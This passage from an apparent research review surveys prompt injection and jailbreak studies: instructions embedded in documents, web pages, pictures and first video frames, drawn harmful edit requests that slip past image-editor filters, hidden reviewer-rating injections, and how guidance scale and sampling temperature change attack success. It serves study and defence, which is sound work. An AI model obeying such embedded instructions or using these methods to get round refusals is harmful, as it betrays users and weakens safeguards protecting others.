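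The later defence *SecInfer* has the same weakness. It generates several responses and selects one that fits the target task. Liu and colleagues report that when the target and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis, it reduced the attack success rate only from 90% to 79%. Misleading data can change the answer in the same way without any instruction, as they point out, so no rule about ignoring commands can fully protect a label.

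The log experiment shows what an output constraint adds to a prompt that already has tags and a warning:

| Task and injection | Tags and warning only | With constrained output as well |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, forged structure | 75% | 38% |
| Summary, forged authority | 44% | 24% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 37% | 10% |
| Recommendation, forged authority | 11% | 20% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 16% |
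| Label, forged authority | 15% | 33% |

The constraint roughly halved the success rates for summaries, but it more than doubled the rate at which forged authority changed labels. The rise for recommendations is close to the margin of error. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model processes the claim of authority before it answers, and that its deference to the claim leads it to choose "benign" more often when few answers are available. Alternatively, the step that forces each response into a permitted form may have turned some unclear responses into "benign". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

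A fixed format restricts a model's output only if software enforces it. In a small test in *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models PDF files with simple sums and four possible answers, A to D. When the file told GPT-4o to answer a single question with E or Z, the model did so.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that write compliance documents. Instructions embedded in the source document broke the required layout in 61% of trials. But checking the layout would not catch the most successful injections, which put false content in the compliance document.

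Enforcing an output format has drawbacks, including some loss of accuracy. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that enforced output grammars can also weaken a model's refusals.

### The format of the incoming material

The format of a model's input is separate from the format of its output. An operator can supply JSON and ask for a free-text summary, or supply plain text and require JSON.

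Mou and colleagues varied only the format of the tool results their agents received, using free-form text, JSON and YAML, which also stores data in named fields. They found "substantially higher attack success rates" with free-form text. They hypothesize that free-form text has no clear boundaries, so a model is more likely to treat an injected sentence as something to act on, while the syntax of JSON and YAML partly isolates it. They did not test this separately. The isolation is probably far from complete, because they also found that injections succeeded more often in the last field of a tool result than in earlier ones.

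*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) supports the finding with injections from real web pages. Its researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, and gave them each page in four formats:

| Format of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
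| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because these inputs were often too long for the smaller models, and a model that fails can't follow the injection. The snapshot rarely caused failures, so it is a fairer comparison, and models still obeyed the injection less than a third as often with it as with plain text. All the rates are low, though, and 3.9% is about 50 of 1,300 runs.

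The researchers explain this differently from Mou and colleagues. Most of the injections were hidden from human visitors, and the page's code shows this. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue, so the injection looks like ordinary content. If they are right, HTML would have less of an advantage when the injection is in visible text, such as a product review.

Boundaries also help only if the attacker can't forge them. In the log experiment, forged structure changed labels 17% of the time, and adding tags and a warning didn't lower that rate. A developer can make forgery harder by escaping incoming text, which means replacing characters that could imitate markup with harmless codes. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, escaping reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini only from 68% to 54%, so most of the attacks worked without intact markup.

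Data formats can also affect injection detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that removing the field names from YAML data cut one detector's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the detector still caught about as many attacks.

A stricter approach is to remove most of the incoming text before the model acts on it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes having a language model extract only the values an agent needs, in a specified format, and argues that an embedded instruction rarely fits the format of a date or an account number. Mou and colleagues skipped fields such as IDs and timestamps when they looked for places to attack, because these can't hold a sentence. For the library notice, such a filter could pass on the new opening hours and discard the request for a poem. It would be much less useful for summarizing or translating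 the notice, because those tasks need the free text that the filter removes.

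## Image and video generators that obey writing in the picture

A filter that keeps only dates and opening hours needs searchable text. A photograph of the library notice contains the same words as pixels, and a model has to recognise the letters before the words can influence it. An instruction in a picture can therefore fail because the model couldn't read it, or because the model read it and didn't follow it.

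### Reading without obeying

In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (October 2025) tested separately whether vision-language models could read text in a picture and whether they obeyed it. These models accept pictures and text and answer in text. Zhu wrote an instruction across a photograph of a tiger and asked each model what the picture showed. The easy instruction was to give a greeting instead of a description, and the hard one was to act as if the animal were a cat. Zhu also asked each model what text was in the picture.

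| Models | Read the text | Gave the greeting | Described a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B, Qwen-VL 7B, MiniGPT 13B, LLaVA 8B, 13B and 32B | Yes | No | No |
| LLaVA 72B, Qwen-VL-Max | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the models could read the sentence, but only the larger ones followed it. Zhu attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions in general. If so, the small models lacked the ability to act on the sentence rather than resisting it. Sun and Miceli-Barone found a similar pattern in translation, where larger models were sometimes easier to hijack. Zhu's evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one photograph and from old models that differ in more than size.

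In the same test, Zhu also kept the weights and the picture the same and changed only the user's question. The larger models reported the sentence when asked what text was in the picture, but obeyed it when asked what the picture showed.

Obedience also depends on how easy the writing is to read. Zhu showed LLaVA 72B 500 photographs of cats and dogs and had it choose each animal's breed from four options. It was right 91% of the time. Zhu then added an instruction to the photographs to name a particular wrong breed. With very faint letters, the model named that breed in at most 37.6% of cases. With letters that stood out more from the background, the figure rose to 76.6%.

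In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an even steeper effect of size. They gave GPT-4-turbo photographs with large, bright text across the middle, and it followed the text 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. When they put eight of the most effective wordings in smaller letters, the model followed them 38% of the time at the largest of the reduced sizes, 10% at two-thirds of that size and never at one-third. The model probably couldn't read the smallest letters, so someone who tested only those might wrongly conclude that it resists instructions in pictures.

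Nagaraja and colleagues sent each picture without a question or request, so the writing in it was the only instruction. Their highest compliance rates may not apply when a user has asked for something else. Much of the evidence on image and video generators has the same limitation.

### Commands drawn on the first frame of a video

An image-to-video generator makes a video from a starting picture and a text prompt. In *In-Video Instructions*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) wrote short commands on the picture instead of in the prompt, often with arrows to show which object should move and where. The typed prompt was always "Follow the instructions step by step." They tested the commercial models Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.5 and the open model Wan 2.2.

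In one of their many impressive examples, a seal follows three numbered commands in order, jumping into the water, swimming to the shore and moving to a marked spot. For a broader comparison, they used VBench, a benchmark that scores generated videos automatically. They wrote each command as a caption above the picture and compared the resulting video with one made by typing the same command as a prompt.

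| VBench score | Veo 3.1, drawn / typed | Kling 2.5, drawn / typed | Wan 2.2, drawn / typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Amount of movement | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.63 |
| Image quality | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
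| Freedom from flicker | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.96 |

Fang and colleagues take the similar scores as evidence that the models can understand text in a picture. But the six scores measure video quality and motion, not whether the video follows the caption, so a smooth, attractive video that ignored the caption could score just as well. The drawn commands did produce more movement, but some of it could be the caption itself fading or drifting.

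Fang and colleagues measured obedience in a small test with human judges. They used a scene with three cars, each with its own command, and generated 24 videos with drawn commands and 24 with a typed prompt. The car told to stop did so in 23 videos with drawn commands and 14 with a typed prompt. The car told to turn right obeyed in 14 and 7 videos respectively, and the car told to reverse obeyed in 5 and 2. Drawn commands probably did better because their position shows which car each one is for, while a typed prompt has to describe the car.

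Some cars counted as obeying the command to stop may have stayed still for another reason, and the test had no videos without commands to show how often this happens. The car told to reverse had another vehicle close behind it, and Fang and colleagues suspect that the model's expectations about traffic worked against the command. If so, obedience depended partly on whether the command made sense in the scene.

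The typed prompt told the models to follow whatever the picture said, which makes the drawn commands legitimate requests from the user. Fang and colleagues say that a user can remove this prompt or write it on the picture. They illustrate this with Kling 2.5 but give no success rates without the typed prompt. Their results therefore don't show how often the models would obey a drawn command if the user typed nothing or typed an unrelated request. They also wrote all the commands themselves, and leave open whether the models react to signs and traffic lights that were already in a scene.

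### Harmful requests drawn on a picture

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors without a typed prompt. Its benchmark, IESBench, contains 1,054 pictures, each with a drawn-on request for a forbidden edit, such as tampering with evidence or removing a copyright mark. A circle or box usually marks the part to change, and an arrow connects it to written or drawn directions.

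The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system did not refuse. By this measure, the success rate was 97.5% for the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit, 94.1% for Seedream 4.5, 80.9% for Nano Banana Pro and 70.3% for GPT Image 1.5. The researchers also ran three open models locally without adding a filter that could refuse, so the success rate for those was 100%.

A system can accept a request and still fail to carry it out, so the 100% figures don't mean the systems always did what was asked. A stricter measure is the share of pictures that a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, rated as both valid edits and highly harmful. This was 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5 and between 70.6% and 90.3% for the other systems. On a sample of results, the judge's scores correlated fairly well with people's scores (0.79).

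The benchmark also includes a typed version of every request. Hou and colleagues used a fifth of the pictures to compare the two versions:

| System | Accepted, typed | Accepted, drawn | Highly harmful result, typed | Highly harmful result, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (online) | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
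| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro refused about half the typed requests but far fewer of the drawn ones. The other two models accepted nearly all requests in both forms, and drawing the requests did not increase their harmful results. They sometimes misread the drawn marks and produced a useless edit.

The gap for the first two systems may come from their filters rather than the image models. A filter that checks the user's text has nothing to check when the text box is empty. The comparison therefore shows that the products are weaker against drawn requests, but not which component fails.

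Hou and colleagues also varied the colour, language, font, size and shape of the marks on seven pictures. Handwriting fonts and languages other than English led to fewer valid edits. Larger marks led to more valid and harmful edits, but also to more refusals, probably because both the editor and its safeguards could read them more easily. With seven pictures, each one changes a rate by 14 percentage points, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

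The researchers tested a defence on the local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit, which uses a vision-language model to read the user's prompt and picture before the image generator starts. They had the vision-language model first assess in words whether the requested edit would be safe. The share of accepted requests fell from 100% to 66.9%, and the share of highly harmful results fell from 90.3% to 61.7%. The defence added little computing time and required no training.

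The vision-language model could therefore recognise many harmful requests that the editor would otherwise have carried out. Dong and colleagues found something similar in text agents, which followed injections even when their internal activations reflected them. But recognition varied with the type of request. With the defence, the editor accepted only 8.1% of requests to restore hidden information but all requests for instructions on dangerous acts. In a separate test with harmful and harmless pictures, the vision-language model detected 75% of the harmful ones when it reasoned before answering and about half when it didn't.

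### When someone else did the writing

IESBench measures jailbreaking rather than prompt injection, because the user draws the request. In an injection, a user would upload somebody else's picture and ask for an ordinary edit, such as a watercolour version, but the picture would contain a written instruction to do something else. The IESBench defence might help little here, because that instruction could be as harmless as the request for a poem in the library notice.

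The rates in IESBench also can't predict how often injection would succeed, because the drawn requests had no typed request to compete with. Sun, Rajan and their co-workers at the University of Waterloo mention an injection attack on image-to-video generators, called VII, which places highly visible instructions in the input picture.

*Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (Sun, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which someone other than the user plants the hidden material, although that material is a logo and not an instruction. The researchers added a very faint car maker's logo to generated pictures with plain backgrounds, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to add various objects, without mentioning a brand. The logo appeared clearly in 45% of the edited pictures when the request was for a car and in 3% when it was for a laptop.

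The model and the pictures were the same for both objects, so as far as an outside customer can tell, the user's request made the difference. Detailed backgrounds reduced the rate for cars to 1%. In a larger test with six patterns, Sun and colleagues counted only pictures in which volunteers had not noticed the pattern before editing. At one moderate strength, the patterns appeared in Gemini's edits an average of 46.7 percentage points more often than in edits of clean pictures.

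Words in a picture can influence how a model edits it. *Not Just Text* (2024) tested pictures containing words with a prompt that asked only for the look of a faded 35mm film photograph. The words still influenced what the new pictures showed, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Adding "ignore text" to the prompt made almost no difference. This is close to injection because the user asked for a style and the picture's text changed the content. But a word can have this effect by association, without the model treating it as a command.

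*Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) tested single words and longer text, including whole prompts, written in the input picture. The text changed the output of GPT-4, Dreamina and several open models, and whole prompts had a greater effect than single words. Text that people could not see still affected GPT-4 and Dreamina. The paper measured the effect with FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, so the results show that the outputs changed but not whether they followed the text.

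### How the guidance scale works

Users of image and video generators can often change the guidance scale. Whether this setting affects how the generators follow embedded text depends on a formula they apply while generating a picture.

Most of them are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. At each step, a network takes the noisy picture z and a condition c, such as the prompt, and estimates the noise as ε(z, c). This estimate is related to the probability of the picture:

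ε(z, c) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(z | c).

Here σ is the amount of noise, and ∇ log p(z | c) is the direction of change that makes z more probable given the condition c. Removing the estimated noise moves the picture in that direction.

A model that uses this estimate directly often follows the prompt too loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore strengthened the condition. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given picture matches the condition is

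p(c | z) ∝ p(z | c) / p(z).

Raising this probability to a power s greater than 1 favours pictures that match the condition especially well. The new target distribution is

p̃(z | c) ∝ p(z) · p(c | z)^s.

Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log p̃(z | c) = ∇ log p(z) + s [∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z)].

Multiplying by −σ turns each gradient into a noise estimate:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)].

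The symbol ∅ means that the condition is missing, and s is the guidance scale. The term in brackets is the difference the condition makes. At s = 0 the model ignores the condition, at s = 1 it uses its ordinary estimate, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference. One network can produce both estimates because its developers remove the condition from some training examples. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as 1 + w, which gives the same formula.)

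The derivation assumes exact probabilities, which a real network only approximates, but the formula still works well in practice. A higher scale usually gives less varied pictures that fit the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans compare this effect to sampling at a low temperature.

An image editor has two conditions, the input picture I and the user's text T. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, gave each its own scale. The probability of an edited picture can be split into factors:

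p(z | I, T) ∝ p(z) · p(I | z) · p(T | z, I).

Raising the second factor to the power s_I and the third to the power s_T, and then repeating the steps above, gives their formula:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, ∅) + s_I [ε(z, I, ∅) − ε(z, ∅, ∅)] + s_T [ε(z, I, T) − ε(z, I, ∅)].

The image scale s_I multiplies what the input picture contributes when no text is given. The text scale s_T multiplies what the user's text adds when the picture is also given. Brooks and colleagues usually got the best edits with s_I between 1 and 1.5 and s_T between 5 and 10.

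### Which scale amplifies the writing

Suppose a photograph of the village library has a sign in the window that asks for the door to be painted red, and a user uploads it and asks for a watercolour. Let a single number describe how strongly one step of the generator pushes the picture towards a red door. The push is 0 with neither input, p with the photograph alone and q with both the photograph and the user's text. The two-scale formula then gives

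push = s_I · p + s_T · (q − p).

The result depends on how the sign affects the model. The sign might work without the user's text, so that p and q are both 1. It might work mainly because the user's text calls for it, for example by asking the model to follow the instructions in the picture, so that p is 0.2 and q is 1. Or the user's text might slightly weaken the sign's effect, so that p is 1 and q is 0.9.

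| How the sign works | s_I = 1, s_T = 7.5 | s_I = 1.5, s_T = 7.5 | s_I = 1, s_T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the user's text (p = 1, q = 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Mainly with the user's text (p = 0.2, q = 1) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Weakened by the user's text (p = 1, q = 0.9) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Raising the image scale strengthens a sign that works by itself. Raising the text scale has no effect on such a sign if the user's request is unrelated, strengthens it if the request calls on it, and weakens it if the request opposes it. The request probably calls on the sign both for Fang and colleagues' drawn commands, because their typed prompt told the models to follow the picture, and for the faint car logo, because it rarely appeared unless the user asked for a car.

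Many newer systems have only one scale and keep the picture in both estimates. Bai, Gandelsman and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model*, describe a video editor of this kind. It makes one estimate with the user's prompt and another with an empty prompt, and both use the source video. The formula becomes

ε̃ = ε(z, I, ∅) + s [ε(z, I, T) − ε(z, I, ∅)],

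which is the two-scale formula with s_I fixed at 1. The first and last columns of the table therefore also describe this system at s = 7.5 and s = 10. Whatever the sign does by itself appears in both estimates and cancels out of the brackets, so no setting of the guidance scale can amplify it. If a developer instead removes both the picture and the text from the second estimate, the push is s · q and a single scale amplifies every effect of the sign.

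The order of the two conditions matters too. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamVideo*, describe an image-to-video model whose formula adds the text first and the picture second:

ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, ∅) + s_T [ε(z, ∅, T) − ε(z, ∅, ∅)] + s_I [ε(z, I, T) − ε(z, ∅, T)].

If the user's text alone has no tendency to produce a red door, the push toward one is s_I · q. The image scale then amplifies the sign's effect even when the sign works mainly through the user's text. In InstructPix2Pix, the text scale would do this instead. Two systems can therefore have settings with the same names and respond to them in opposite ways.

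A developer can also add an image scale to a system that lacks one. *Count Once, Carry Through* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for video generators that draw the wrong number of objects. Its method compares estimates made with a clean reference frame and with a noisy copy of it, then multiplies the difference by a scale. A scale of 1 gives ordinary guidance, which uses the clean frame in both of its estimates, and higher values strengthen the frame's influence. The method uses a higher scale on the counted objects than on the background, so it would amplify writing on one of those objects more than writing on a wall in the background.

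All of this is a prediction from the formulas and could fail in practice. A diffusion model repeats the step many times, and each estimate depends on the picture so far, so the final effect may not be proportional to the push in one step.

The value of p is also uncertain. Without a text prompt, an image editor mostly reproduces its input, so the photograph alone would push the output towards the door's original colour, and p could be zero or negative. Raising the image scale would then preserve the letters on the sign but make the editor less likely to follow the written instruction. An image-to-video generator has to generate movement even without a prompt, so a drawn command seems more likely to affect its output directly.

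The picture can enter a system twice. The editor that Bai and colleagues adapted also passes the source picture to the vision-language model that processes the user's prompt. Writing in the picture could therefore reach the generator mixed with the user's text, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

### What experiments with guidance have measured

It is unclear whether anyone has tested the prediction directly, by varying the guidance scale and counting how often a generator obeys embedded text. The experiments below instead measure how strongly the scale changes an edit or how well the output follows what the user typed.

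Brooks and colleagues held the text scale at 7.5 and varied the image scale from 1.0 to 2.2. Higher image scales kept the output closer to the original picture but weakened the edit. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) describes the same trade-off in InstructPix2Pix and notes that a high text scale can change the picture too much. A high image scale would therefore work against any instruction that requires a visible change, including an embedded one.

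Changing the visual style has a similar drawback. *SynCDR* (2024) used InstructPix2Pix to turn photographs of birds into paintings, with image scales from 1 to 1.6. At the lowest scale, the edit sometimes changed the bird so much that it no longer looked like the same kind. The paper settled on 1.2 because it gave the best accuracy in a later task. A low image scale might also destroy writing in the photograph, though the model could already have acted on it by then.

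In Bai and colleagues' video editor, edits made without guidance were often incomplete and stayed close to the source, while a guidance scale of 4 made them more pronounced. They compared example videos and gave no success rates. Guidance can also have side effects that seem unrelated to the condition. Wang and colleagues found that a higher image scale increased the brightness and contrast of their videos, which might make writing in the first frame easier or harder to read.

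The best measurements of obedience to a typed prompt come from *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026), which tested Mochi, an open video model, on prompts that tend to fail. Raising the guidance scale reduced the failure rate from 47.2% to 29.7% for rare combinations, such as a beach with snow. For events that had to happen late in the video, the rate went from 49.5% to 52.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

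The larger scale also failed to help with negations, such as a request for a road without vehicles. It repaired 17.1% of the failures, while generating the video again with different random noise repaired 25.0%. Kang and Zwicker found that the model reacted more strongly to the negated part in prompts that failed than in those that succeeded. They suggest that mentioning vehicles makes the model more likely to show them, even after the word "no", and that a larger scale only strengthens this effect.

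A request to ignore the writing in a picture is also a negation. If it works like other negations, raising the text scale to enforce it could fail or even make the writing more influential. That would fit the result in *Not Just Text*, where "ignore text" had almost no effect, but neither study tested such a request with a raised text scale. Kang and Zwicker also got different results on a second video model, so their findings on Mochi may not apply to other models.

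Evidence about visual style is even weaker. *Not Just Text* shows that writing can influence an edit whose prompt specifies a film style, but it covers only one style, so it can't show whether another would reduce the influence. Some editors accept a picture as an example of the style the user wants. *EasyV2V* (Mai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such reference images help a video editor match a style more closely. A reference image can also be another source of embedded text, for example if the user chooses a poster with a slogan on it.

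A direct test could use the photograph of the library with the sign in its window. The tester would vary the two scales and the requested style while keeping the model and the starting noise fixed, and would count red doors separately from legible signs. A second photograph with a blank sign would show how often the door turns red anyway. The tester would also need to repeat the whole comparison with many starting noises, since in Kang and Zwicker's study changing the noise alone reversed a quarter of the failures on negations.

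## Temperature and repeated sampling

A higher temperature makes a model's output more random. This could change how often, on average, the model obeys embedded instructions. It could also make the outcome for a single input less predictable, even if the average stays the same. Measurements so far mostly show a small effect on the average and a larger one on single inputs.

The comparisons of temperature below change only the sampling settings, so they are the cleanest kind of same-weights comparison.

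### The average rate of obedience

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, measured the effect on injection directly. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 300 prompts with three sampling settings:

| Setting | Top-p | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | None | 46.0% | 40.3% to 51.7% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.90 | 48.4% | 42.7% to 54.1% |
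| Temperature 0.7 | 0.95 | 52.1% | 46.4% to 57.8% |

The rate rises at each step, but the intervals overlap. If the true rates were equal and the runs independent, a gap of at least 6.1 points between the first and last rows would appear about 13% of the time. Top-p also changed between the rows, so even if the rise is real, temperature may not be the only cause. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so a higher value lets in more unlikely tokens.

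Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found an even smaller change in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model the role of a customer service agent that should discuss only its company's products, then sent it messages telling it to do something else. It obeyed 86 messages at temperature 0.3, 87 at 0.7 and 95 at 1.3, probably out of 300, the size of the paper's main set of injections. That would make the rates 29%, 29% and 32%, compared with 28% in the paper's main test. The instructions were in the customer's own message, not in a document, so this tests whether the model keeps to the operator's rules.

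Temperature also made no difference to a strong attack on AI systems that review scientific papers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid instructions in white text in papers submitted to a conference. At temperature 0.9, the most effective instruction raised DeepSeek-Chat's average rating from 7.06 to 9.86 out of 10. In a repeat test on 50 papers, the attack was equally effective at all four temperatures tried. Ratings were already near the maximum, so this result can't rule out that higher temperatures make the attack more effective. It does show that lowering the temperature doesn't protect against an instruction the model follows almost every time.

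Results for jailbreak attacks are more mixed. Park and colleagues varied the temperature for three attacks on Llama-2-7B, including LAA, whose success rate had risen from 2% to 58% when they changed only the system prompt. With no special system prompt, LAA's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. On their main set of 50 requests, that is a rise from one success to ten, which is unlikely to be chance. The second attack, PAIR, showed no clear trend, with success rates between 0% and 18%.

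LAA's success rates differed most between system prompts at temperature 0, and the differences shrank as the temperature rose. For the third attack, AutoDAN, success rates were almost the same under every system prompt at temperature 0 but spread apart at higher temperatures. Someone who tested AutoDAN only at temperature 0 would have concluded that the system prompt hardly mattered.

LAA was originally tested at temperature 1.0, AutoDAN at 0.7 and PAIR at 0. Comparing the three attacks' published success rates therefore mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of the temperature. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature.

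### How the average can stay the same while outcomes change

In the earlier example of the library notice, the first word of the translation scored 2 points higher than the first word of the poem. Suppose there is a second notice for which the poem's word scores 2 points higher, and that the first word decides what the model writes. If d is the poem's score minus the translation's score, the chance of getting a poem is

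P(poem) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

For the first notice d is −2, and for the second it is 2. This gives the following results:

| Setting | First notice gives a poem | Second notice gives a poem | Average | First notice gives a poem at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| T = 1 | 12% | 88% | 50% | 72% |
| T = 2 | 27% | 73% | 50% | 96% |

The average is 50% in every row, so a tester who reported only the average would miss how the results for the first notice change with temperature. With greedy decoding, the model always translates that notice correctly, but at T = 2 it writes a poem about once in four tries.

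The average stays the same here because the two notices are equally far from the point where the model would switch. If most inputs were just short of that point, raising the temperature would increase the average, because the model would sometimes obey instructions it never obeys under greedy decoding. If most were just past it, the average would fall. LAA's rise from 2% to 20% fits the first case. Park and colleagues also suggest that the attack relies partly on randomness in the output.

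Temperature hardly affects inputs far from the switching point. If the translation's word scored 10 points higher than the poem's, the chance of a poem at T = 1 would be about 1 in 22,000. This may be why the averages in the injection tests moved so little. In Yu and colleagues' tests of Qwen-2.5-7B, some kinds of injection succeeded 83% to 100% of the time and others never did, which leaves few close cases for temperature to affect.

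The example is simpler than a real model, which samples every token separately and can switch between the user's task and the attacker's partway through an answer. At very high temperatures, a model also starts to write nonsense that carries out neither task.

Even so, Chouldechova and colleagues found the same pattern in real jailbreak data. They estimated the success probability for each of 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average for a single attempt was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the probabilities for individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose.

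There is less evidence of this kind for injection. Wen and colleagues sampled repeatedly and found that, on some of their prompts, the model followed the injected instructions in some samples and resisted them in others. On these prompts, it resisted 57% of the time. They selected the prompts because the outcomes varied, so the figure doesn't show how common such prompts are.

### How often the outcome changes

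The most detailed study of stability, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), measures refusals of harmful requests, not injection. It tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

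Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of responses to a request that received the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N.

Here N is the number of responses and each n is the number with that label. If a model refuses a request 12 times out of 20, complies partially 5 times and complies fully 3 times, the index is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 1 means that every response got the same label. Larsen also reports the flip rate, the share of requests for which at least one response got a different label from the others. Over all 20 responses, the flip rate was between 18% and 28%, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed and only the seed changing, the rates were as follows:

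| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The flip rate rose in all four models, but the average rate of full compliance did not. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to count as help.

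The flip rate can be above zero even at temperature 0. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but small rounding differences in the graphics processors can change which token scores highest. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. *The Great Pretender* also reports that some models vary under greedy decoding.

The judge also caused some of the flips. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and for 9 of these the judge did not give all five the same label. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore scoring errors. The judge was sampling at temperature 1, which probably contributed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labeled identical responses differently on only 1 of 643 requests, so judge noise is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5.1% to 23.6%. Judge noise could still be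 higher for responses that are harder to label than the identical ones, many of which were probably plain refusals.

Many flips were also only between refusal and partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across all 20 responses was 24.9% with three labels, but 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. The index was below 0.8 for 89% of these requests, but for none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen argues that safety training gives models clear guidance about self-harm but leaves it less clear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful.

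An injected instruction can instead be a close case because it is unclear whether the user wants the model to obey it. That is all the model has to work out for the library notice, whose request for a poem is harmless. Larsen's flip rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often injection outcomes change.

Larsen also asked how many responses a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Using three responses at temperature 1 raised the match rate to 94.8%. When the majority came from all 20 responses across the four temperatures, one response matched it 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten if the tester mixes temperatures.

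These figures are somewhat inflated, because the responses being checked also helped to determine the majority. More importantly, the majority label can hide rare failures that a security tester needs to find. If a model obeys an embedded instruction 5% of the time, its majority label is "resisted", and a tester who samples three responses will miss the failure 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 59 responses.

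### Attackers who can try again

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a rare failure matters more than the average suggests. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports preliminary results for harmful requests that the researchers sent directly, with no jailbreak technique. They counted a request as successful if at least one of the sampled responses was harmful:

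| Model and temperature | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, T = 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B, T = 1 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, T = 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, T = 1 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

With one try, temperatures 0.7 and 1 gave the same rate for each model, and greedy decoding gave a slightly higher one (8% for Gemma and 16% for Llama). With 100 or more tries, temperature 1 was more dangerous for both models, a difference that a test with one response per request would have missed.

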